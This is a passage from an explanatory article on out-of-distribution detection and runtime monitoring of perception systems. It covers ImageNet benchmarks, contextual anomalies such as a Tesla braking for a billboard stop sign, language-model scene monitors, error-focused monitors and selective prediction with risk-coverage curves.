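Here P(correct) is the share of ImageNet images that the classifier labels correctly, and the two A values are the first two rows of the table. At 77% accuracy, the formula gives about 0.795 for the MSP and 0.807 for the maximum logit, close to the values the researchers measured. The maximum logit is slightly worse on correctly labelled images, so its whole advantage comes from accepting more of the mislabelled ones.

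Whether this is an improvement depends on what the detector is meant to detect. If a classifier trained on cats and dogs labels a picture of a cat as a dog, a detector of new classes should accept the picture because cats are a familiar class, but a detector of errors should reject it.

### Newer networks and harder images

These results are for convolutional networks available in 2023. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on newer and larger networks and built a benchmark from mistakes in ImageNet.

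An earlier project had checked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and left 2,597 of them without any of the 1,000 labels. Two annotators independently examined each of these, with a third joining when they disagreed. They used a language model's description, reverse image search and comparisons with similar ImageNet classes. They accepted an image as OOD only if they could name what it showed and no ImageNet class appeared anywhere in it.

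This left 655 images in 522 classes. One shows a tayra, a South American relative of the weasel, that ImageNet had labelled as a weasel. Another shows a small waterfall labelled as a valley. The annotators found a familiar class after all in 962 of the other images. For 980, more than a third of the candidates, they could not settle on an answer even with plenty of time and evidence.

The table gives the share of OOD images that the best of the 21 detectors accepted when it accepted 95% of familiar images.

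| Network | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.9% | 64.1% | 80.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 9.8% | 33.5% | 69.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 5.5% | 25.7% | 67.8% |
| DINOv3-7B | 8.6% | 38.4% | 64.4% |
| EVA02-L | 5.8% | 18.8% | 65.0% |

Part of the 2023 pattern held for every network: the new classes became harder to find as their images came from sources closer to ImageNet. Rozumnyi and colleagues note that even ImageNet-OOD takes its images from outside the standard ImageNet collection, which may leave small differences that a detector can use.

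Detection of new classes has nevertheless improved considerably. The best AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose from 0.856 with ResNet-50 to 0.962 with EVA02-L. As in Li and colleagues' comparison, some of this gain may come from familiarity with the new classes, because EVA02-L, ConvNeXtV2-L and ViT-B/16 were all trained on ImageNet-21K labels. DINOv3-7B was pretrained without labels, and its AUROC of 0.900 was lower but still above ResNet-50's.

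The finding that elaborate detectors hardly improve on the MSP does not hold for all the newer networks. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best detector beat the MSP by 2.4 points of AUROC with ResNet-50, but by 9.8 points with EVA02-L, scoring 0.842 against the MSP's 0.744. Choosing the best of 21 detectors after seeing the results exaggerates its advantage, but six related distance and similarity scores all reached at least 0.832 with EVA02-L. The advantage was smaller at the strict threshold, where the best detector accepted 65.0% of the OOD images and the MSP accepted 70.5%.

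The high error rates on Fi-ImageNet-1k don't estimate how often detectors miss new things in general, because the people who first labelled ImageNet had already mislabelled every one of these images, and more than half show close relatives of the class in the original label. The training images went through similar labelling, so some networks may have learned from images of tayras labelled as weasels. With 655 images, the sampling error is under 4 percentage points either way, too small to explain the gap between these error rates and those on the other benchmarks.

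Older benchmarks can also make detectors look worse than they are, because some OOD datasets contain familiar classes by mistake and a detector that correctly accepts those images is marked wrong. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared 11 popular OOD datasets with small samples of them from which other researchers had removed such images. On average, EVA02-L's best detectors accepted 22.6% of the images in the full datasets and 12.2% in the cleaned samples. Differences in image style make detectors look better than they are, so the score on an uncleaned dataset from another source could be too high or too low.

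Zero-shot detectors, which compare an image with lists of names, work much better when the lists include the true names of the new classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight networks that link images to text. When the names of possible OOD classes came from a general list of dictionary words, the detectors let through an average of 74.6% of Fi-ImageNet-1k. When a language model suggested 20 look-alikes for each ImageNet class, the share fell to 58.6%. With the true names of the OOD classes, it was 13.8%, and 6.0% for the best network. The features therefore contain most of the information needed to tell a tayra from a weasel, but a detector can use it only if someone has thought to list tayras beforehand. In Xu and colleagues' test on birds, random words worked almost as well as careful guesses, which suggests that the choice of names matters most when the new classes closely resemble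 the old ones.

### New objects inside familiar scenes

A car's camera usually shows several objects at once. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels the box, so each box needs its own OOD score. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, examined what these scores respond to.

A box has properties that have nothing to do with the meaning of its contents. A car that the edge of the picture cuts in half is still a car, but its score may change. Suppose small boxes with familiar objects have distance scores around 10, large ones have scores around 0, and unfamiliar objects score 2 higher at either size, all with a standard deviation of 1. Within each size, an unfamiliar object has the higher score in about 92% of pairs. Across sizes, a small box always scores higher, whatever it contains. If both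 sizes are equally common, half of all pairs mix sizes and are right half the time, so the overall AUROC is

½ × 0.92 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.71

Lee and colleagues remove this effect by comparing each new box only with familiar boxes that are similar in size and match it in whether they touch the edge of the image. If there are n such boxes and m of them look at least as unusual as the new one, the new box gets the value (1 + m)/(n + 1), and a low value raises an alarm. With 99 familiar boxes, of which 3 look at least as unusual, the value is 0.04. For one detector trained on PASCAL-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, comparing boxes only within size groups raised the average AUROC of a feature distance from 0.742 to 0.918.

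In another test the correction lowered the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.944. The familiar objects came from driving videos, where only 2.7% of the boxes touched the edge of the image, compared with about a third in the two OOD datasets. Touching the edge alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.65, so part of the original score came from how people had framed the photographs.

The standard benchmark for this task takes familiar and new objects from different datasets, so a score could also depend on the scene around the box. Lee and colleagues tested this by placing boxes on patches of background where the object detector had found nothing. A score that depends only on objects should not separate background in familiar images from background in OOD images. On these boxes, the AUROC of SAFE, a small network trained on the object detector's internal features, was up to 44 points from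 chance. Lee and colleagues' own method stayed within 6 points of chance in three pairs of datasets but was 23.5 points from it in the fourth. Some of these boxes may contain an unfamiliar object that the detector missed, which would make a score look more dependent on the scene than it is.

A second check avoids that problem by taking the familiar objects from MS-COCO, which also supplied the new ones. SAFE's AUROC fell by 28.4 points, from about 0.79 to roughly chance. For the other nine methods, including the MSP, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC changed by at most 3.4 points. So object detection confirms the pattern for one method that had looked strong, but the source of the pictures had little effect on most methods' results on that pair of datasets.

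## Familiar objects in misleading arrangements

In the benchmarks so far, detectors had to flag new kinds of objects. A contextual anomaly contains only familiar objects, but their arrangement misleads the system. The standard examples come from two incidents with Tesla cars in 2021.

In April of that year, a Tesla owner named Andy Weedman noticed that his car kept braking at a spot with no stop sign while he was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. Futurism, a technology news site, described a video in which the car slows from 35 mph to a full stop in the middle of the road. The cause was a nearby billboard that told drivers to stop for school buses and included a picture of a stop sign, according to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*.

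The other incident became public in June. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* describes a car travelling at about 80 mph behind a truck loaded with switched-off traffic lights. The car's display showed a continuous stream of traffic lights on the highway ahead. According to Futurism, the car never seemed to brake for them, but Elhafsi and colleagues write that such trucks have caused Autopilot to disengage. The truck therefore mainly shows that the car can misperceive the road, and the billboard is the clearer example of a wrong action.

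The car recognised the objects correctly both times, since the billboard did show a stop sign and the truck was carrying traffic lights. But the system wrongly treated the picture as an instruction to stop and the lights as signals standing on the highway. Business Insider also reported that owners had seen their Teslas mistake the sun for a red light, which is a different kind of error because there was no traffic light to recognise.

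### Why a perfect object detector raises no alarm

Suppose an object detector labels everything correctly and scores each object for how unfamiliar it looks. Behind a truck carrying a traffic light, it reports a truck (0.1), a traffic light (0.1) and a road (0.05). At a junction where a truck is waiting at a red light, it reports the same objects with the same scores. A monitor that takes the highest or average score gives both scenes the same result, so no threshold can separate them. Better recognition wouldn't help, since every label is already right. The scenes differ only in the relation between the truck and the light, which a list of objects doesn't include.

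Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, build this relation into their definition. Let R(o_i, o_j) be the relation between two objects in the scene, and let C be the set of relations that one expects on a road. Then

A = 1 if R(o_i, o_j) is not in C for at least one pair of objects, and A = 0 otherwise

where A = 1 marks an anomaly. "Waiting at" is an expected relation between a truck and a traffic light, and "carrying" is not. *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (2026) has a similar account, in which two parts of an image are each plausible alone but do not fit together.

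Someone still has to decide what belongs in C. Whether a relation is misleading depends on the system that acts on it, so rarity is not quite the right test. Trucks carry traffic lights whenever a city installs new ones, and a person would find nothing odd about a stop sign on a road-safety billboard. These scenes matter because a planner might treat the cargo or the picture as an instruction.

Elhafsi and colleagues note that the labels in common driving datasets, such as BDD100K, do not distinguish working traffic lights from those that a driver should ignore. Even an object detector with perfect estimates of its own uncertainty could therefore report a stop sign on a billboard with full confidence. Engineers could add a label such as "traffic light as cargo", which would make a truck carrying traffic lights an ordinary recognition problem, but they would have to think of each misleading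 arrangement in advance.

### Describing the scene to a language model

People see at once that a traffic light on a truck is cargo. Elhafsi and colleagues reasoned that a language model might have picked up the same background knowledge from its training text, and they built a monitor around one. It works in four steps:

1. Twice a second, the monitor takes an image from the car's forward-facing camera.
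2. An object detector called OWL-ViT searches the image for phrases from a list that the researchers wrote. It is an open-vocabulary detector, which means that it can look for any phrase and not only for a fixed set of classes. The phrases combine objects with settings, such as "near the road" or "on a billboard".
3. The monitor inserts the phrases that OWL-ViT found into a fixed prompt. For each object, the prompt asks whether it is common to see while driving, whether it can influence the vehicle's behaviour, whether the vehicle can drive safely in its presence, and whether it could cause an unsafe or unpredictable manoeuvre.
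4. The language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, answers the questions for each object in turn. It labels each object normal or anomalous, and then does the same for the whole scene.

The prompt also contains a worked example with a cyclist on the sidewalk, a car on the road, and a pedestrian holding a bright green balloon. The cyclist and the car are normal, but the balloon is an anomaly because the vehicle might mistake it for a green light.

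The language model receives only the phrases, not the image. It also has no information about what the car's own software has detected or is about to do, so its answer is about what could confuse a self-driving car in general.

### Results in a driving simulator

Elhafsi and colleagues tested the monitor in CARLA, a driving simulator. They built 10 normal drives past stop signs and 10 past traffic lights. In another 16 drives, the car passed a billboard or poster showing a stop sign, and in 18 it encountered a truck carrying a traffic light. In the last 15, an airplane, a boat, an elephant, a robot or a train appeared in the next lane. The car's rules were to stop at any stop sign that its object detector found and to obey whatever colour it read from a traffic light.

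Two more conventional monitors served as comparisons for the language model. SCOD estimates the epistemic uncertainty of the car's object detector, or how much predictions would vary among networks that fit the training data about as well as the detector does. The other monitor computes a Mahalanobis distance from the image features of the normal drives. Each raised an alarm when its score exceeded the 95th percentile of scores from normal drives.

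The table shows the share of anomalies each monitor caught. False alarms are the share of half-second steps with an alarm when no anomaly was in view. In the second row, the language model received correct descriptions from the simulator instead of OWL-ViT's phrases.

| Monitor | Stop sign on billboard | Traffic light on truck | Strange object | All anomalies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
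| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 92% | 22% |
| Language model, true descriptions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 30% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis | 31% | 47% | 67% | 48% | 21% |

The strange objects are not contextual anomalies, since an elephant on a road is unusual whatever stands next to it. Of the other 35 anomalies, the language model detected 31, and SCOD and the Mahalanobis distance detected 14 each.

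Most of the conventional monitors' successes can be explained without assuming that they detected a misleading arrangement. Elhafsi and colleagues used a model of Tesla's Cybertruck to carry the traffic lights, and the car's object detector often failed to find the truck, so SCOD could respond to that recognition failure. Many of the strange objects looked like cartoons, which made them easier to detect with a distance that measures visual novelty.

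Giving the language model correct descriptions removed nearly two-thirds of its false alarms. OWL-ViT often reported objects as being "on a billboard" when there was no billboard, perhaps because the simulator's lighting made the background look flat. For example, it described an ordinary stop sign as "an image of a stop sign on a billboard". The language model's answer was reasonable given that incorrect description.

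It also made its own mistakes. It flagged "a building by the road" because the building could block the view, though it accepted the same phrase in other scenes. It passed one billboard as normal on the grounds that an autonomous vehicle should be able to recognise and obey stop signs. Reordering the objects in the prompt reversed both answers, although the scenes had not changed.

### Catching perception errors

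The monitors rank differently when they are tested on detecting recognition errors. Elhafsi and colleagues used the normal drives to test whether each monitor raised an alarm when the car's object detector misplaced or mislabelled something. They left out the drives with anomalies because it is debatable whether labelling a picture of a stop sign "stop sign" is an error. For this test, they set the thresholds of SCOD and the Mahalanobis distance to give a false alarm rate of roughly 50%.

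| Monitor | Alarms when the object detector was wrong | Alarms when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 9% | 42% |
| SCOD | 80% | 46% |
| Mahalanobis | 39% | 55% |

SCOD did best, with a detection rate of 80%, but it also raised false alarms on nearly half of the correct observations. The language model caught almost nothing. This is unsurprising, because its scene description came from OWL-ViT and didn't include what the car's own detector had reported.

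Elhafsi and colleagues say the Mahalanobis distance has some ability to detect perception errors, but the table doesn't support this. The Mahalanobis distance and the language model both raised alarms more often when the object detector was right than when it was wrong, so both were worse than chance at identifying recognition errors.

The two tests show that the monitors complement each other, as Elhafsi and colleagues argue. But running SCOD and the language model together might not give a good monitor, because the combination would raise a false alarm whenever either one did.

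### How the test counted alarms

Elhafsi and colleagues measured the language model's 92% hit rate and its 22% false alarm rate differently. They divided each drive into periods with the anomaly in view and periods without it. If the model raised an alarm at any step while the anomaly was in view, they counted the whole period as a hit, but they counted false alarms separately at every step.

This favours monitors that raise many alarms. Suppose a monitor raises them at random on 22% of steps, each independent of the others, and an anomaly stays in view for ten steps, or five seconds. The monitor misses the anomaly only if all ten steps pass without an alarm, which has a probability of

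0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.08

It would therefore appear to catch the anomaly about 92% of the time, the same as the reported figure, with alarms unrelated to the road.

The match is partly a coincidence, because the 22% averages two quite different rates. In the normal drives, the language model raised false alarms on 32% of steps. The published table gives 37%, which must be a mistake because it also gives a true negative rate of 68%, and the two have to add up to 100%. In the drives with an anomaly, the rate was 12% while the anomaly was out of view. This rate is better for estimating lucky hits because it comes from the same drives as the hits. The next table repeats the calculation for each monitor, using its own rate from those drives.

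| Monitor | False alarms per step | Lucky hits in ten steps | Reported hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 12% | 72% | 92% |
| Language model, true descriptions | 5% | 40% | 100% |
| SCOD | 9% | 61% | 30% |
| Mahalanobis | 37% | 99% | 48% |

The calculation implies that the Mahalanobis distance should have caught nearly every anomaly by chance, but it caught less than half. Either its alarms came in runs, which is likely because successive images look alike, or the anomalies were in view for much less than five seconds. Either would make chance detections rarer than calculated, for the language model too. The language model caught all 50 anomalies at a low false alarm rate when given true descriptions, which is practically impossible by chance, so it did respond to the anomalies in at least that case.

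The results for the trucks are less convincing. With OWL-ViT's descriptions, the language model caught 84%, but the false alarm rate in those drives was 20%, which would give 89% hits by chance over ten steps. The 84% is therefore weak evidence that the model recognised anything about the trucks.

The true descriptions also leave the language model much less to detect. Whoever wrote that a truck is carrying a traffic light had already identified the relation that makes the scene misleading, so the model only has to judge whether that relation matters.

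Counting one alarm as a hit can be reasonable, because a single timely warning may be enough. But the same standard should then apply to the normal drives. The 20 normal drives contained 803 steps, or about 40 steps (20 seconds) each. The language model raised false alarms on 32% of these steps, an average of about 13 per drive. With true descriptions, it still raised about four per drive.

*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* used the same simulated scenarios but scored both hits and false alarms image by image. It tested GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that receives the image directly, with a prompt close to the original. It also tested two detectors based on DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels. One divides the image into 256 patches and flags those whose features differ from all patches seen in normal drives. The other outlines each object and averages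 the features inside the outline. Both discard small isolated alarms.

Each cell in the table gives the share of anomalous images caught, followed by the share of normal images flagged.

| Detector | Traffic light on truck | Stop sign on billboard | Strange object | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% / 6% | 12% / 3% | 62% / 8% | 33% / 3% |
| DINOv2, patches | 37% / 38% | 4% / 33% | 57% / 33% | 36% / 36% |
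| DINOv2, objects | 54% / 17% | 17% / 11% | 37% / 18% | 44% / 17% |

GPT-4o detected only 12% of the billboard images, far below the earlier monitor's 94%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models and their inputs differ and GPT-4o raised far fewer false alarms. But the difference in how detections were counted could account for much of the gap. If GPT-4o's alarms were independent from one image to the next, a 12% chance per image would produce at least one alarm in ten images about 72% of the time.

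The patch detector follows the pattern of earlier distance-based methods. It did best on the strange objects, which never appeared in the normal drives, and it flagged billboards less often than normal scenes. In the truck scenes, it sometimes marked the Cybertruck but not the traffic light. Working with whole objects helped more with the trucks, but the billboards remained difficult.

Some of GPT-4o's answers were right for the wrong reason. It labelled one truck scene an anomaly because the truck seemed badly aligned, and said of the traffic light only that its colour was unclear. It called one billboard normal because the stop sign was a useful safety reminder, which is true for a human driver. Neither answer mentions that a self-driving car might obey the light or the sign.

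### A robot arm and look-alike objects

In their second experiment, Elhafsi and colleagues tested whether the language model could predict failures of a system that had no explicit rules. The system was CLIPort, a neural network that controls a robot arm. It learned by imitating demonstrations and turns a camera image and an instruction directly into movements. In a simulator, the arm had to put two blocks of one colour into bowls of another colour.

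The researchers ran 250 episodes of each of three versions of the task. The first had only the blocks and bowls. The second added a neutral distractor that looked nothing like them, such as a honey dipper. The third added a look-alike, such as a spatula with a square purple head next to purple blocks. CLIPort had been trained on many of these household objects in other tasks, so a look-alike was a familiar object in a place where it could mislead the model.

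The simulator gave the language model a correct description of the table. The researchers prompted the model to compare each object's shape and colour with those of the blocks and bowls, and to flag any similarity "just in case". They left worked examples out of the prompt because they had found that the model copied them too closely in its answers.

For comparison, they trained an autoencoder on images from CLIPort's training tasks and flagged scenes it reconstructed badly. The language model flagged 86% of the episodes with a look-alike and 16% of those with a neutral distractor. The autoencoder flagged 51% and 24%, respectively. The language model did not flag a light brown fedora beside an orange bowl, although the two looked similar, because it relied on descriptions in words, and "light brown" and "orange" are different colour names.

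The language model was therefore much better at finding objects that a person would expect to confuse the robot. This is a different task from predicting whether the robot would fail. For each outcome, the table gives the share of episodes in which each monitor raised an alarm.

| Distractor | Outcome | Episodes | Language model | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike | success | 114 | 90% | 50% |
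| Look-alike | failure | 136 | 83% | 51% |
| Neutral | success | 136 | 16% | 20% |
| Neutral | failure | 114 | 15% | 29% |

With a look-alike on the table, the language model flagged 113 of the 136 failures and 103 of the 114 successes. Within each version of the task, it raised alarms slightly more often before a success than before a failure. Over both versions together, it flagged 52% of failures and 50% of successes. The autoencoder, which was worse at recognising look-alikes, flagged 41% of failures and 34% of successes, making it a slightly better but still poor predictor of failure.

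Look-alikes made failure more likely. The arm failed in about 30% of episodes without any distractor, 46% with a neutral one and 54% with a look-alike. It sometimes picked up the purple spatula as if it were a block. But it also failed for no visible reason, for instance by reaching repeatedly for an empty part of the table, and no description of the objects could predict that kind of failure.

Misleading arrangements were easier to identify for the simulated car because its rules made it stop for every pictured stop sign it detected. An arrangement that looked misleading to a person therefore also misled the car. A learned controller can be confused by quite different arrangements from those that look confusing to people.

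### Newer language models

Newer models replaced text-davinci-003 long ago, so its errors are a poor guide to what current models can do. The later studies often change the test as well as the model, which makes progress hard to measure.

Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, kept the original design but used photographs of 12 real situations that had caused trouble for automated vehicles. The situations included a truck carrying traffic lights, a truck with printed stop signs, and a car with a picture of cyclists on its rear. OWL-ViT generated a description of each scene for four language models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

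All 48 published answers were "Anomaly". Since the set contained no normal scenes, a program that always printed "Anomaly" would have done equally well. The researchers had also added phrases for the 12 situations to OWL-ViT's vocabulary, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights", so the test doesn't show whether the system could describe an arrangement that nobody had listed.

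Loukas and colleagues compare the models mainly by their stated confidence, which ranged from 5% to 95%. For the truck with traffic lights, two models gave 85%, one gave 60% and one gave 18%. Loukas and colleagues treat high confidence as a strength, but without normal scenes for comparison, they can't tell whether a confident model can recognize anomalies or just tends to call everything an anomaly.

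A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so it needs no separate description. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model, Cosmos-Reason1-7B, which NVIDIA adapted for robotics, as a monitor running alongside a car's main software. One test used still images of damaged and undamaged roads, and another used video clips from practice material for the British hazard perception test.

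| Test | Share with an anomaly | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | 79% | 47.0% | 37.6% | 82.8% |
| Video | 27% | 77.3% | 46.7% | 37.8% |

The still-image results look better in the last column because anomalies were so common among the still images. Flagging every still image would have made 79% of alarms correct, so the model's 82.8% was a small improvement. If 79% of the video segments had contained a hazard, 86% of the model's video alarms would have been correct at the same hit and false-alarm rates.

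Runwal and colleagues wanted at least 80% of alarms to be correct, and they report that the system meets this goal. They base this on still images, but the monitor is meant for video, where 37.8% of alarms were correct. They acknowledge that it misses their other goal of catching at least 90% of hazards. One version of the model, compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory, caught only 10.6% of the hazards in the videos and raised false alarms on 10% of the other segments, so its alarms barely distinguished hazardous segments from safe ones.

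The study also repeats the problem of mixed datasets. A detector that learns what undamaged roads look like separated still images of damaged and undamaged roads almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1. But the two sets came from different collections, with different cameras and places, and Runwal and colleagues attribute the result mainly to that difference. Neither of their tests covers a misread traffic signal, so they provide little evidence about the truck or the billboard.

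Brusnicki and colleagues report much better results on real driving photographs. They asked a vision-language model to describe separately the street, the signs and barriers, the moving objects, and the weather and light, and then to judge from the image and these descriptions whether the scene was anomalous. This method caught about 18.5 percentage points more of the anomalies than simpler prompts did. They then used it to label about 10,000 images and trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model to give the answer in one step. The smaller model caught 90.8% of anomalies and classified 93.8% of images correctly. Since half the test images were anomalous, its false alarm rate must have been about 3%.

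That is far better than the earlier monitors, but "anomaly" has a broader meaning here. The photographs come from CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes, and about 61% of the images that people reviewed counted as anomalous. Many of these probably show unusual objects or obstructions rather than ordinary objects in a misleading arrangement. A language model also produced the initial labels, which two people then checked and corrected, so a model that tends to give similar answers may have an advantage.

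Outside driving, *CAVE* (2025) tested vision-language models on real photographs with something out of place. The best model, GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 57%. F1 combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is low if either is low. The models did better with surprising and severe anomalies than with those that required spatial reasoning. This suggests they may struggle with cases like the truck, where the clue is what the traffic light is attached to.

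The test closest to the Tesla incidents uses generated video. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model judge whether a car's action suited the scene. The clips included traffic signals carried as cargo and a stop sign on a billboard. In one version of the test, the model caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture, but only 19 of 40 cases in which the car ignored a real hazard that looked unusual, such as a fire hose lying across the lane.

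## Inputs on which the model would be wrong

The look-alike objects made the robot arm more likely to fail, but a monitor that detected them couldn't distinguish the arm's failures from its successes. An engineer who mainly cares about errors could instead design the detector to find errors. Guérin and colleagues argue that this is the real purpose of a runtime monitor. In their view, researchers adopted OOD detection as a substitute for error detection because they believed that a network has learned whatever its training data contain.

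Let f(x) be the model's answer to input x, and Ω(x) the correct answer. The model's scope is the set

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

A perfect monitor accepts every input in D_f and rejects all others. Since the definition contains f, each network needs its own monitor.

Checking whether the prediction equals the correct answer works well for class labels. If the answer is a position in an image, the prediction almost never matches it exactly, so someone has to decide how large an error still counts as correct.

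### What a perfect OOD detector misses

The training distribution and the model's scope can differ in two ways. A network may handle a novel input correctly, in which case an OOD detector that rejects it makes the system less available without making it safer. A network may also be wrong on an input from the training distribution, which an OOD detector is designed to accept.

Guérin and colleagues report that a network labels ordinary CIFAR-10 images with 93.7% accuracy and images brightened by a factor of 2 with 80.4% accuracy. If the network receives 10,000 images of each kind, it makes 630 errors on the ordinary images and 1,960 on the brightened ones. A perfect OOD detector rejects all the brightened images and accepts all the ordinary ones. It therefore catches 76% of the 2,590 errors, but only 19.6% of the images it rejects are mislabeled. The table repeats the calculation with other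 images in place of the brightened ones.

| Second set of 10,000 images | Errors in that set | Share of all errors caught | Share of alarms that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightened by a factor of 2 | 1,960 | 76% | 19.6% |
| Brightened by a factor of 3 | 4,480 | 88% | 44.8% |
| Brightened by a factor of 4 | 6,210 | 91% | 62.1% |
| New classes | 10,000 | 94% | 100% |

The detector is perfect in every row. It finds errors better in the lower rows only because the network makes more errors on the second set. When the second set consists of new classes, every input the detector flags is one the network gets wrong, but the detector still misses the 630 errors on ordinary images.

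The 94% also depends on new classes making up half the input. If they made up 1%, 10,000 images would include 100 new-class images and about 624 errors on ordinary ones. The perfect OOD detector would then catch 100 of 724 errors, or 14%.

Guérin and colleagues ran this kind of test on a larger scale. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers as ordinary data, and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three sets had new classes, three had changed brightness, added blur or coarser pixels, and three had adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes that make a network fail. With two network architectures, this gave 54 combinations. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by rejecting exactly the images that came from the OOD set.

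In the 18 combinations with new classes, the median share of errors caught was below 0.93. It was lower still for altered images and attacks, where many of the alarms were for correct answers. The result for new classes follows from the classifiers' error rates on ordinary images and the sizes of the two sets, so better OOD detection could not raise it.

They also compared six real monitors: the MSP and the energy score, each with and without ReAct, the Mahalanobis distance, and Outside-the-Box. Outside-the-Box draws the smallest boxes that contain the features of the training images and flags anything outside them. Pairwise statistical tests ranked the monitors differently depending on whether the target was errors or OOD images. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out at detecting OOD images. ReAct's benefit was also easier to see when the target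 was errors. A developer who chose a monitor from its OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

A monitor meant to catch the model's errors should also be built differently. One of the networks tested misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and these images tended to have unusual features, which stretched the boxes. Leaving such images out when drawing the boxes raised the average share of errors caught from 0.75 to 0.77, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 0.68. The gain was small but consistent across the 54 combinations.

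### Declining to answer

Selective prediction gives a model the option of declining to answer. In medicine, the declined cases can go to a specialist, a use that *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) examines for cervical screening. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If g(x) is 1 when the model answers and 0 when it declines, and ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, then

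coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) g(x)] / E[g(x)]

where E is the average over inputs. Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too. Plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) traces to work by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010.

The table lists five images in decreasing order of the model's confidence. Each row gives the coverage and risk when the model answers that image and all those above it.

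| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.90 | wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 0.70 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

The area under this curve, the AURC, summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes it as the average risk over all the rows, here (0 + 0 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.40) / 5 ≈ 0.20. If both wrong answers had the lowest confidence, the AURC would be 0.13. If the model declined images at random, its expected risk would be 40% at every level of coverage, so the AURC would be 0.40. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this random baseline in chemistry.

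Even the best ordering has an AURC of 0.13, because the model still makes its two errors when it answers everything. The AURC therefore improves both when the model makes fewer errors and when it gives them lower confidence. An AUROC with errors as the target measures only whether errors get lower confidence than correct answers.

### Four fields with one purpose

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends the AURC as the main measure for any method meant to catch a classifier's errors. The paper identifies four research fields with that stated purpose: OOD detection, selective classification, misclassification detection and uncertainty quantification. Each field had its own measures and mostly compared its methods with others from the same field. OOD researchers tested only on new classes, while the other three fields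 tested almost only on ordinary images.

Comparing methods by their AUROC for detecting errors can be misleading. Some methods change how the classifier trains, and so change which images it gets wrong. A method that makes a classifier worse may add errors that are easy to detect, which raises the method's AUROC.

ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the probability the classifier gave to the true class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it detected errors with a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random parts switched off and averages the outputs. But training with dropout made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the AURC was 0.067 with dropout and 0.073 with ConfidNet, so dropout left fewer undetected errors overall. On CIFAR-10, the two AURCs were almost equal.

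The main experiment compared about a dozen scores on photographs, house numbers, wildlife-camera pictures and medical images. Each row below gives the AURC, as a percentage, for two of the scores on a vision transformer. CIFAR-100 and the wildlife pictures are the training data.

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, unseen members of known groups | 7.0% | 15.8% |
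| CIFAR-100 with noise, blur and similar damage | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 and new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100 and new classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 and house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| Wildlife, ordinary | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| Wildlife and unseen species | 26.7% | 36.0% |

Values are high in the rows with new classes partly because the model is wrong about every image from a new class. For those rows, Jaeger and colleagues left out images of familiar classes that the model mislabelled, so that the result would depend on how well a score detects images from new classes.

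No method from the literature beat the MSP across the full range of tests. The MSP, or its average over dropout runs, was best or nearly best on ordinary images and on familiar classes with a changed appearance. Methods from OOD detection did best mainly when the new classes came from very different datasets, although the table shows that this depends on the pair of datasets. ImageNet-OOD later showed a similar advantage for the MSP when the goal was to detect the model's errors.

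These results predate several of the strongest current detectors. In a more recent comparison, Rozumnyi and colleagues found larger gains over the MSP on newer networks, but they tested how well detectors identify new classes, so the comparison doesn't show whether those detectors are also better at catching errors.

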